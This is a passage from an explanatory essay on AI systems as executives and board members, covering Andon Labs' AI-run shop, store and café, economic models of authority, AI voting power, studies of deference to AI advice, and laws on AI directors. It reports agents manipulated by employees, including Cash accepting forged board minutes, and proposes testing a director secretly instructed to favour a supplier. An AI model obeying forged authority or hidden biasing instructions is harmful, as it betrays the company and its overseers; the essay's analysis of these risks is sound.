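Cash was a poor supervisor partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

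The agents were also easily confused about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the experimenters had to restore Cash to the post.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal found a similar weakness when they tested the agents in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. According to the Journal, a reporter also presented forged board minutes suspending the powers of Cash, the AI chief executive, and Cash eventually accepted them.

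### A store and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses with employees. Co-founder Lukas Petersson describes them as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), although people still do the physical work. In each business a lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. In April the company opened Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 100,000 dollars and instructions to make a profit. Luna got the store ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff, according to SFist (2026). The founders said they did not expect the store to make much money.

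People disagree about how much Luna decides. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the company gave Luna authority over stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and the choice of employees. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who thought that humans still had to rubber-stamp every decision. A clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

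The best-documented decision at the store is the dismissal in August 2026 of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Headlines announced that an AI had fired a human for the first time. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it and had to be reminded. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. So Luna probably places routine orders by itself, while people approve anything that could lead to a lawsuit.

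The store has done badly as a business. By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the store except to advertise Andon Labs. The publicity may well be worth more to Andon Labs than the sales, and in September the company offered other businesses early access to Pion, the platform that runs its agents.

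Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. Mona did less well at day-to-day management. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

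Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text that the model can consider at once. Once an old order falls outside that limit, the agent can no longer take it into account. Claudius's renewed discounts and Luna's forgotten policy look like the same kind of problem, although three different models were involved. Losing track of last month's decisions would be a serious liability in a chief executive, but better record-keeping software may fix much of this.

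By mid-May the café had taken 5,700 dollars in sales and spent more than 16,000 of its 21,000-dollar budget, some of it on one-off opening costs. By November those costs no longer explained the losses. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days that month, and that on many of those days Mona's own running costs equalled or exceeded revenue. Many cafés with human managers fail too, so Andon Labs would need a similar café with a human manager and the same budget to separate Mona's mistakes from a poor location or a weak idea.

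### The parts of a board's job that nobody has tested

These tests measure profit in a simulation, the quality of a discussion and the running of a small shop. A chief executive needs to be good at all three, though at a large company other people would order supplies. Boards have a different job. They judge the chief executive, replace one who fails, deal with conflicts of interest and are accountable for the result.

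None of the experiments required an AI system to decide whether to dismiss a chief executive. In the Cambridge game, the AI itself faced dismissal. Seymour Cash supervised another agent but could not replace it, and Luna's employee had broken a written rule so often that the case needed little judgment. Directors usually have to decide on weaker evidence. For example, sales may have fallen for two years, while the chief executive blames the market and the only detailed figures come from the chief executive's own staff.

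A simulation could test whether an AI board would dismiss the right managers. Researchers could give the board ten companies with falling profits, five run by competent managers in a bad market and five by managers hiding their mistakes, and count how many managers of each kind it dismissed. Human directors would have to judge the same companies for comparison, because nobody knows how often they get such decisions right either. The agents' record in Project Vend suggests that an AI board might be too ready to believe a confident manager, but those agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones could do better.

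Conflicts of interest would be harder to simulate because an AI director's conflicts, like SKAI's, would come mainly from whoever controls its instructions and data. A useful experiment would be to give one AI director a hidden instruction to favour a supplier and see whether the other directors notice.

No experiment can make an AI system responsible for its decisions in the way a director is. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, legally employs the staff and bears any losses Andon Market makes. It would also have to defend the decision if the dismissed clerk sued, so it had good reason to review Luna's recommendation before acting on it.

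## How can one tell whether the AI or the humans decide?

The AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco store recommended dismissing the clerk, and people reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. They made the decision only if they would have rejected a poor recommendation. Otherwise the system did, and the record of the dismissal looks the same either way. Economists studied this problem in human organisations long before anyone announced an AI director, and much of what they worked out also applies to AI systems.

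### An adviser who knows more than the board

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. These correspond to nominal and effective authority. The paper attributes the gap between the two to differences in information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

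Their model has a superior, such as a board, and a subordinate, such as its managers. An AI adviser can take the managers' place. For each item the board must decide, there are several possible projects, which all look alike at first. At least one would do serious harm, so nobody wants to pick blindly. The directors study the item and work out the best choice with probability E, and the adviser has a recommendation with probability e. If the directors have worked out the best choice, they make it, whatever the adviser recommends. If they haven't, they follow the adviser's recommendation rather than guess or do nothing. The adviser therefore settles an item with probability (1 − E)e.

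Suppose the directors work out one item in five for themselves (E = 0.2) and the adviser has a recommendation on nine in ten (e = 0.9). The directors then settle 20 per cent of the items and the adviser settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. On the other 8 per cent nobody has a view and nothing happens. This assumes that the adviser is equally likely to have a recommendation whether or not the directors have worked the item out. Without that assumption, the adviser's share would still be between 70 and 80 per cent.

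An adviser's influence depends heavily on trust. If the directors suspect that a recommendation could be harmful, they can reject everything the adviser proposes, and the adviser then decides nothing, however much it knows. Aghion and Tirole add that even an ignorant superior can benefit from the right to refuse, by withholding approval until the subordinate rules out the harmful options with verifiable evidence. A board that can't value a company itself could still insist on seeing the contracts behind an AI system's valuation.

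The 72 per cent also gives every item equal weight, regardless of its importance. A board might leave forty routine approvals to its adviser and spend a month on one merger. Aghion and Tirole expect sensible superiors to do this, and to build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, because subordinates who expect constant interference stop making an effort.

#### Why directors read less when the adviser improves

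The directors' effort (E) can vary, and several of the causes Aghion and Tirole identify for low effort are familiar from boardrooms. Superiors with too much to oversee learn little about each item. Urgent decisions get only a quick look. Directors who don't get involved until the annual report reaches them usually have to rubber-stamp it. When several people share the benefit of checking, each has less reason to do it, although having more people to check may make up for that.

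A better adviser also gives directors less reason to study an item themselves. In the model, their gain from studying it is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of the best project, e is the probability that the adviser has a recommendation, and α is the fraction of B the directors can expect if they follow that recommendation. If α is 0.8, studying the item is worth 0.6B when the adviser has a recommendation half the time, but only 0.28B when it has one 90 per cent of the time.

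If the directors' chance of working out an item rises in proportion to that gain, a board with E = 0.43 under the weaker adviser has E = 0.2 under the stronger one. The adviser's share of the items rises from 29 to 72 per cent. It would have risen to only 51 per cent if the directors had kept reading as before, so nearly half of the increase comes from the directors reading less.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an owner who has both a human decision maker and an AI system. They find the same loss of effort, which they call falling "asleep at the wheel", and it can be large enough that a better AI is not worth adopting. In one case, the human makes the final decision, and the human's favourite project is worth a fraction α of the best one to the owner. The AI helps the owner only if its chance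 of finding the best project is higher than α. If α is 0.8, an AI that finds the best project 70 per cent of the time leaves the owner worse off than having no AI. The exact threshold depends on a convenient assumption about the cost of effort. The more general result is that people try harder when the decision is theirs, which is an argument for leaving it with them even when the AI is good.

An adviser can also make it easier for the directors to study a matter themselves. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who can pass on information that makes projects easier to investigate, which raises E. If his aims differ too much from his superior's, he withholds it, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. Managers who decide what an AI system shows the directors could have the same motive. An AI tool raises E when it shows a director the clause on page 60, and e when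 it sends her a verdict. The same product can do both, depending on whether she asks it what the contract contains or how to vote.

### A vote and a veto

One can also measure the influence of an AI system with a vote by how often its vote would be pivotal, meaning that casting it the other way would change the outcome. The usual measure, named after Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf, assumes that every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, and counts the combinations of votes in which a given member is pivotal.

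Business Insider reported in 2014 that VITAL would be the sixth member of Deep Knowledge Ventures' board, with a vote on each investment. A majority of six is four, so VITAL's vote would decide the outcome if exactly three of the five partners were in favour. That happens in 10 of the 32 ways the partners can vote, or 31 per cent. The figure is the same for each partner's vote.

By 2017 VITAL was formally an observer, but the partners had agreed not to invest without its approval. Suppose an investment needed approval from VITAL and at least three of the five partners. VITAL's vote would be pivotal, meaning that it would decide the outcome, whenever at least three partners were in favour, which is 16 of the 32 combinations of partner votes, or 50 per cent. A partner's vote would be pivotal only if VITAL approved and the other four partners split evenly, which is about 19 per cent of the possible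 combinations. Without VITAL, the figure for each partner would be 37.5 per cent, so the veto halved their voting power. VITAL therefore had more power as an observer than it had with a seat, as long as the partners kept to their agreement.

SKAI was one of seven voting members when it joined Samruk-Kazyna's board. Its vote decides the outcome if the six humans split three to three, which they do in 20 of the 64 possible combinations of their votes, again 31 per cent. The board gained an eighth member on 20 December 2025, but Samruk-Kazyna records that he missed all three remaining meetings that year, so at most seven members voted at any of them.

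Directors aren't equally likely to vote yes or no, and the results change a great deal if they usually agree. The last column of the table assumes that each human votes yes nine times in ten, independently of the others.

| Position of the AI | Pivotal when | Humans equally likely to vote yes or no | Humans vote yes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL as sixth member | Exactly three of five partners say yes | 31% | 7% |
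| VITAL with a veto | At least three of five partners say yes | 50% | 99% |
| SKAI as seventh member | The six humans split evenly | 31% | 1.5% |

The more readily the humans approve proposals, the less an ordinary vote matters and the more a veto matters. SKAI's vote is never pivotal if the board always agrees, or if four of the six humans reliably vote together, which is plausible when all six owe their seats to the government. In either case, SKAI has no power unless it influences the others before they vote.

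Kazakhstan's prime minister, who chairs the board, plainly has more power than SKAI, because the prime minister leads the government that appoints the other members and can remove SKAI. The same arithmetic gives the two equal power because it counts only votes.

### What happens before the vote

Whoever drafts a board's agenda can influence its decisions in ways that a count of votes would miss. Suppose three directors must choose between building a factory, buying a rival and paying a dividend. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers the rival, then the dividend, then the factory. The third prefers the dividend, then the factory, then the rival. Two of the three then prefer the factory to the rival, two prefer the rival to the dividend, and two prefer the dividend to the factory. If the board compares two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the option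 held back for the last vote always wins. An AI system that drafts the agenda could therefore produce any of the three results without having a vote. Preferences seldom form such a cycle, and directors who noticed the problem could vote tactically, but the order of business can matter even without a cycle.

Filtering is a more common source of power. A system might screen 200 companies and send the board five, having rejected the other 195, probably without any director seeing their names. The directors may argue over the five, reject four, and feel, with some reason, that they are in charge. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes the same problem in research teams: whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the others can shape a decision without any right of approval. It adds that a human checkpoint can become a formality, and that supplying explanations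 or confidence scores has not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

#### Who configures the system

If software filters the options, the power may belong to whoever set it up. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that using AI agents still leaves a gap between who holds authority on paper and who has control. Unlike human staff, agents do not tend to build up informal power of their own, so that power goes to the people who design and configure them, often with little scrutiny.

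Some of those people work for the supplier and have never heard of the company. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested how far the developer's choices limit what a model will recommend. Four models each answered 20 business dilemmas, 50 times under each wording. In one dilemma, tests at a food plant show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the contamination or halt production until it finds the source. Park then repeated the dilemmas with added pressure, such as a warning that the company would go bankrupt within months unless it cut costs.

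Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training in which a developer adjusts a model to its standards of safety and honesty. The earlier version favoured the option closer to those standards in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and the pressure changed its majority answer in 20 of the 30 cases based on those 10. The later version favoured that option in 19 dilemmas, and its majority answer changed in 5 of 57 cases. The majority answer of a small OpenAI model changed in 15 of 60 cases, and that of a small Anthropic model in 1 of 60.

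A firm answer can still be a good one, since looming bankruptcy is a poor reason to sell contaminated food. These were also small models answering short questions, and a board can ignore what they recommend. But a board that relies on such a model should know that there are some recommendations it will almost never make. In a second test, Park had the two Llama versions rank five groups with a stake in a company. The earlier version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. After the training, shareholders came first in 28 per cent and customers in 42 per cent. Either order could be defended, but a company that adopts the model gets one of them without having discussed it. The supplier's power extends to thousands of companies but can't easily be aimed at one board's decision, whereas the employee who writes the prompt can influence a particular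 decision more precisely.

### How readily people follow AI advice

All of this matters more when people accept AI advice without scepticism, as the ChatGPT users did in an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives (Çelebi 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). The participants saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker, and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss their forecasts in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone submitted a second forecast.

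On average, the executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT group also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than its first, while the peer group's second forecasts proved more accurate.

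The accuracy result is weaker than it looks because it rests on one share price on one date. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply that month, the same optimistic forecasts would have looked accurate. The version of ChatGPT also had no current market data. The change in the forecasts is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the share price did afterwards. Even so, one group used ChatGPT alone while the other worked together without it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having nobody to argue with. Both effects may also be present when a chief executive consults a chatbot alone.

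#### The disappearing "I don't know"

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser who has learned nothing admits it. Language models seldom admit this, which pushes e, the probability that the adviser makes a recommendation, towards 1 whether or not the answers are good. If E, the probability that the board is itself informed, stays at 0.2, the adviser would decide 80 per cent of the items, including those the board would otherwise have left alone.

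Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how an AI model's answers affect the people who receive them. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that the AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following it could not count as sensible delegation.

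In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. A film quiz differs greatly from a board meeting, and directors who know their industry may be harder to sway. But one of the most useful conclusions a board can reach is that it doesn't know enough to decide yet, and this seems to be the first conclusion people stop reaching when they have a ready answer.

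#### AI as a member of the group

In the 2023 experiment in which groups of two teachers and an AI ranked school essays, the teachers' opinions suggest a smaller role for the AI than the groups' decisions do. The teachers regarded the AI as a secondary member, but Zheng and colleagues found that nine of the ten groups ended with the ranking it had proposed at the start. In the tenth, the AI changed its ranking at the teachers' suggestion. Of the 11 teachers who had disagreed with the AI at first, 7 adopted its ranking.

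Most teachers who changed their minds credited the other teacher's arguments. They may have been right, but in seven groups one teacher already agreed with the AI, which left the other outnumbered. Five of the seven outnumbered teachers adopted the majority's view, and the other two moved closer to it. One of them still disagreed after hearing her colleague out, but said that when she saw the AI had reached the same result, "I doubted myself". The AI had broken a tie between two humans, but the final vote was often unanimous, so anyone who read only the final votes would conclude that the AI's vote had made no difference.

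Zheng and colleagues ran no groups without an AI, so nobody knows how many groups would have reached the same ranking anyway. The model had learned from human markers' scores, so it may have ranked the essays as most teachers would. Repeating the experiment with three humans, one of whom reads out the AI's ranking as their own, would show how much of the effect came from the AI and how much from being outnumbered.

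A later study, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), varied the number of AI agents in a group. People and agents described the same abstract shape to one another in random pairs over 40 rounds. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they tended to adapt to the humans' descriptions, though that condition had only three agents. When they made up a third, they supplied 60.7 per cent of the words in the final descriptions, and the humans moved towards the agents more than the agents moved towards them. One reason is that the agents, which all ran on the same model, began with similar descriptions, while the humans' descriptions varied widely.

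Describing a shape involves no money and no vote, so the percentages won't carry over to a board, though the pattern might. A board with one AI among seven directors is close to the condition in which the humans led. But if four of the six humans have also asked the same model for its view, the model has a much larger presence on the board than its one seat suggests. Chen and colleagues also found that telling the agents to stick to their own expressions more than doubled a measure of their influence on the content of the result, relative to their influence on its wording. One line in a prompt can therefore change how much influence an AI member has.

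Asking several AI systems may help a little. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment with 348 participants in which people advised by a small panel of AIs were more accurate than people advised by one, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. The paper also examines the pressure to conform that a panel can create when its members agree.

Deference to an AI may be harder to detect than deference to a powerful colleague. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that an AI that gave its reasons swayed people's moral choices about as much as other humans did. Under human influence, however, 56 per cent of the answers people gave aloud differed sharply from those they wrote down privately, compared with fewer than 3 per cent under the AI's influence. A secret ballot could therefore reveal that directors were only humouring their chair, but it would probably not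 reveal that they were deferring to an AI, because their private votes would match what they had said aloud.

### Five questions to ask about any case

No single number captures who decides, but five questions cover most of it:

1. Would the outcome have been different without the AI?
2. How often do the humans overrule it, and on what?
3. Who chose the options and the information?
4. Who can switch it off or change its instructions?
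5. Who answers for the result?

The first question is the most important and the hardest to answer afterwards, since people who have read a recommendation can't easily recall what they thought before. Directors could write down their view of each item before reading the AI system's recommendation. A company could also estimate E directly with a version of the film quiz, by giving its directors twenty old proposals with the AI system's recommendations attached, secretly reversing ten of the recommendations, and counting how many of the reversed ones the directors followed.

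Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to lose. Software doesn't hold back out of caution, but proposals the board would reject can still be filtered out in other ways. A system trained on a board's past decisions will tend to recommend what that board already likes. Managers may pass on only the recommendations they expect to succeed, and an executive can reword a question until the software gives the answer they want. A low rate of overruling is therefore ambiguous. A high rate is better evidence that the humans choose among the options in front of them, but, as the 200 companies show, it isn't evidence about the options they never saw. Aghion and Tirole also propose looking at who benefits from the decisions and whom people in the organisation try to please. If division heads start writing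 their proposals to please the software rather than the directors, they think the software decides.

A board has less practical power to switch off an AI system when doing so would be expensive. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the action afterwards at a cost. The superior will then tolerate any mistake that costs less than reversing it. If a company has dismissed the analysts who used to do the system's work, switching the system off becomes more expensive, so the board will tolerate larger errors even though its legal power over the system has not changed.

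Legal responsibility for a decision is poor evidence of who made it, because the law can hold directors responsible for decisions they barely looked at. Responsibility still matters, because people who will bear the consequences have a reason to check. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by paying participants ten cents for each correct answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that measured confidence, these stakes led participants with access to AI to consult it less often and get 17 per cent of answers right instead of 10. People without the AI got 33 per cent right under the same stakes, so the stakes recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The effect could be larger for directors, who have far more to lose than ten cents.

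#### SKAI and Krafton's chatbot

The table applies the questions to SKAI, which has a board seat, and to ChatGPT, which did not have one when Krafton's chief executive used it to plan how to avoid a payment to the former owners of a game studio.

| Question | SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna | ChatGPT at Krafton |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcome without it? | No known example | Probably the same aim, perhaps a different method |
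| How often overruled? | Not public | Its first answer was set aside; Krafton followed most of its later plan |
| Who chose the options? | Humans set the agenda; who writes the prompts is not public | The chief executive set the goal; ChatGPT proposed the steps |
| Who can switch it off? | The government | The chief executive, at any moment |
| Who answers? | The fund and its human directors | Krafton, which lost in court and then settled |

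SKAI's seat gives it a formal power that ChatGPT never had, but there is no sign that this power has changed anything. Samruk-Kazyna's board issued 213 instructions in 2025. Identifying even one that would have been different without SKAI would be better evidence of its influence than its attendance record. Without such evidence, the most likely answer is that the government decides, as it did before SKAI arrived. The fund's other AI assistants may well have more influence. They have no seats, but they help managers prepare decisions, and an assistant that leaves a supplier off a shortlist affects the result before any director votes.

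Krafton's chief executive overruled ChatGPT on whether to proceed against the studio, but the company carried out most of the chatbot's plan for how to do it. Some of those steps might not have occurred to him otherwise, so the chatbot had some effective authority over the method and very little over the aim. VITAL's veto is the clearer example of power without a seat because, if Kaminskiy's account is accurate, it stopped investments that the partners wanted to make.

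### Is following good advice still deciding?

One could object that these tests ask too much of directors. A patient who takes the medicine her doctor prescribes has decided to take it, even if she couldn't have chosen it herself and has never refused a prescription. Boards have long followed lawyers and bankers on matters the directors only half understood. If an AI system gives better advice than the directors could work out alone, they would be foolish to overrule it just to show their independence, and they should be expected to overrule good advice rarely.

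Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who knows the alternatives and chooses not to interfere from one who rubber-stamps decisions without knowing enough to interfere. Both approve everything, so counting refusals can't tell them apart. The difference is in how they would respond to bad advice. A patient who always follows her doctor's advice is still deciding if she would stop taking a medicine that made her ill, or would question a dose ten times the usual one. She doesn't need to understand the chemistry, but she must be able to notice some kinds of failure.

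The objection is also stronger for rules than for single cases. The partners who used VITAL decided not to invest without the program's approval, which was a real decision that they could revoke. But while the rule stood, the program determined which companies it excluded, and a partner who said "we decided against that company" would have been describing the program's result. The humans had decided how much to trust the system, which then decided the individual case.

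The humans keep their part in that arrangement only if they continue to check whether the rule works. With a veto, this takes deliberate effort because they no longer see what happens to the rejected companies.

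## Should the law let an AI hold the seat?

Boards can already follow an AI system's advice at every vote, so a law allowing AI directors would mainly change who holds the title and who is responsible for the result. Supporters think an AI could be a more independent director than any human. Opponents reply that the software would serve whoever controls it, and that nobody could hold it accountable. Delaware officials have drafted a bill for a new kind of company managed by an AI system.

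### A director with no friends

In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li (2024) argues that term limits, outside audits and fuller disclosure have failed to produce truly independent directors, and that AI could succeed. An "artificial fiduciary" would join the board as an outside director with duties to the company and its shareholders.

Resnick (2026), in *The Independence Illusion*, defends the idea of AI directors by describing how human directors fall short. Unlike software, which has no friends or career to protect, human directors can pass every formal test of independence and still owe their seats to the managers who approved their nomination. In one of Resnick's examples, the payments company Block paid $300 million for Tidal, a struggling music service owned by Jay-Z, a friend of Block's founder, Jack Dorsey. A Delaware court called the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision"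 but dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, because friendship alone does not disqualify a director. In another case, Delaware's Supreme Court did doubt the independence of a director who co-owned a private plane with the person whose interests were at stake. Resnick concludes that judges rely on impression to decide which ties compromise a director's independence.

Resnick wants the law either to accept AI directors or to stop treating independence as its goal. But a legislature could reasonably want directors who are fairly independent, know the business and can persuade their colleagues, even if they are less independent than a machine might be.

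Li does not propose to hand over the whole board. According to Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors*, a review of Li's article, AI directors would be a minority, with a role "between a human fiduciary and a tool". Li suggests several safeguards:

- a minimum number of human directors
- term limits for AI directors, and rules on their votes and the renewal of their contracts
- a right for shareholders to sue them
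- varied sources of data, and impartial people to write the code and choose the data
- protection for the company's confidential information

Li concedes that an AI director would lack social connections and struggle with hard ethical choices, and that it could become a "super director" whose colleagues defer to it. The most important safeguard is having impartial people build the system, but this is also the hardest to provide, and a company that could reliably find such people could put some of them on its board.

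Heminway is not persuaded, and would not suggest an AI director to the boards she serves on or advises. But she asks how different Li's AI directors would be from the public AI tools that directors already use, which aren't customised for board work. A purpose-built system that the whole board knows about could well be safer than chatbots that directors each use privately.

### Who controls the software?

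In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche accuse enthusiasts of comparing supposedly perfect machines with fallible humans. Their main objection is that if managers choose the software, suppliers will design it to suit managers. A program that sets executives' pay would then find the best package that existing practices allow, which may not be the best one for shareholders.

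A supplier could try to build a reputation for software that protects shareholders. Enriques and Zetzsche think this could work for standard products but not for customised ones, because managers have to supply much of the input for customised software. This creates a trade-off for AI directors, since a standard system would have little information about the company, while one trained on the company's papers would get most of its information from the managers it was supposed to monitor.

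Resnick replies that an AI director needs to be better than today's directors, not perfect, and that people can test and correct its biases but can't correct the effect of a director's friendships. The point about testing is a good one, because a company could give a system the papers for the Tidal purchase twice, once with the real seller's name and once with a stranger's, and see whether the advice changed. Nobody can run that test on a human director who already knows the seller.

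Anyone who can remove a bias from an AI director's software can also add one, even the night before a vote, so the system's independence depends on who can change it. It might be more independent than most human directors if shareholders or directors with no stake in the decision chose the supplier, paid it and controlled the instructions, but it would be less independent than almost any human director if the chief executive did these things.

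Enriques and Zetzsche want a board committee to oversee contracts with programmers and review the settings of important algorithms. They would also require listed companies to disclose how they govern such technology. Both measures would be useful whether or not an AI had a board seat.

Some of the other objections Enriques and Zetzsche raised in 2020 are weaker now. They argued that software could not handle cases that call for discretion and that it depended on narrow training data. Many compliance tools, they noted, had been trained on the emails of about 150 people at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud. Current language models learn from far more text and can discuss cases they have never seen. But Enriques and Zetzsche also wrote that past data do not show whether a company should keep its chief executive. That still seems right, and nobody has tested an AI board on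 such a decision.

### Bias and board diversity

The legal scholars Muzaffer Eroğlu and Meltem Karatepe Kaya have examined how AI could affect board diversity. For example, software that picks candidates by comparing them with past directors would tend to favour people with similar careers. Bias can also be unintentional. Enriques and Zetzsche cite a study of online advertisements for science and engineering courses, in which an algorithm meant to be neutral between the sexes reached more men because women cost more to reach.

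Human boards also tend to choose people like themselves, and a program's bias is easier to measure than a nomination committee's. Bias is therefore a reason to test the software, but not necessarily to reject it.

A further problem would arise if many companies elected the same AI director. Each board might gain a new point of view, but boards would become more alike, and one flaw could affect hundreds of companies at once. American antitrust law generally bars a person from being a director of two competing companies, partly to stop the companies from sharing secrets or fixing prices. A legislature that allowed AI directors would have to decide whether two copies of one model count as the same director.

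### A director with nothing to lose

Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that no person or machine should run a business unless the law can impose duties on them and hold them to account. Software has no savings, reputation or liberty to lose, so a court's declaration that an AI director had broken its duty of care would not penalize it.

Li would answer by looking at the purpose of directors' duties, citing the law professor Eugene Volokh's argument that society needs compassionate judgment rather than compassionate judges. By the same reasoning, fear of punishment is unnecessary for a director that reliably puts the company first. American directors seldom pay damages for carelessness anyway, so the threat of punishment that an AI escapes is weaker than it seems.

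This is a fair answer to the part of the objection about deterrence. But accountability also provides money for people who suffer a loss and requires someone to explain what happened. After the American bank Wells Fargo admitted opening about 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge, members of Congress questioned its executives at several hearings. An AI director could write good testimony, but legislators would still want to question whoever had chosen the system and left it in place.

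#### Who would pay?

Enriques and Zetzsche report that the Oxford law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller proposed compulsory liability insurance for companies run by software. The insurer would pay victims, so it would have a reason to inspect the system before covering it. But insurers might charge more than an AI director's vote is worth. They set prices from past claims, and there are almost none for AI directors. A fault in a popular model could also produce hundreds of claims in the same month.

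Making the supplier liable would put the cost on the business best able to repair the model. This would work for clear defects, such as a system that invents a clause in a contract, but it would work badly for poor judgment, because the supplier does not control which documents the company provides or what it asks. A supplier that earns 50,000 dollars a year from a licence will either refuse liability for a 400-million-dollar acquisition or sell a system so cautious that it opposes every deal.

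A simpler solution is to have a human sponsor nominate the AI and agree to pay for its mistakes, but a sponsor who is liable for every vote will want to approve every vote. The sponsor would then be the director in practice, and the AI would be an adviser.

Limited legal personality would let an AI system own a fund that victims could claim from. The legal scholar Sergio Gramitto Ricci, whom Enriques and Zetzsche cite, finds a possible model in the Roman law of slavery. A Roman slave could own nothing, but a master could set aside property for the slave to trade with, and creditors could usually claim only up to the value of that property. Victims of an AI's decisions could likewise recover no more than the fund holds, so a fund of $1 million would cover only a tenth of a $10 million loss. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) considers full legal personality for a future self-aware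 AI, which could then serve as a director or officer. Personality would allow people to sue such a system, but it would not guarantee that the system could pay.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware proposal combines a sponsor, a fund and a separate legal person. In 2025 the state's legislators asked its AI Commission to plan a regulatory sandbox, which BillTrack50 describes as a supervised trial with temporary exemptions from some legal requirements. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need three-fifths of each house because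 it imposes a tax. It would not change who can join the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation.

An AIC would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. It could test one line of business for up to two years, and could do business only with organisations, because the draft's definition of a trading partner excludes individuals. Quinn introduces the plan with the example of Andon Market, the AI-run store in San Francisco, but a store that sells to the public would not qualify under the current wording.

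Software may not know or intend anything in the legal sense, so the draft presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This neatly avoids making a court decide whether the system has a mind. But the presumption is severe, since a language model can derive a great deal from its training, including obscure laws that no human manager would remember.

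#### What the owner would owe

The owner would have to give the AIC enough capital, and would then usually not be liable for its debts. The main exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The AIC could buy insurance but would not have to.

Another clause may undo much of this protection. The owner must add money as needed to keep the AIC's assets above its debts plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and creditors can enforce that obligation. Suppose the minimum is 1 million dollars, and an AIC with 3 million in cash and no debts causes 10 million in damage. Its assets would then have to exceed 11 million, so the owner would have to add more than 8 million. A court might read the clause more narrowly, since the drafters are unlikely to have meant to undo the protection they gave owners.

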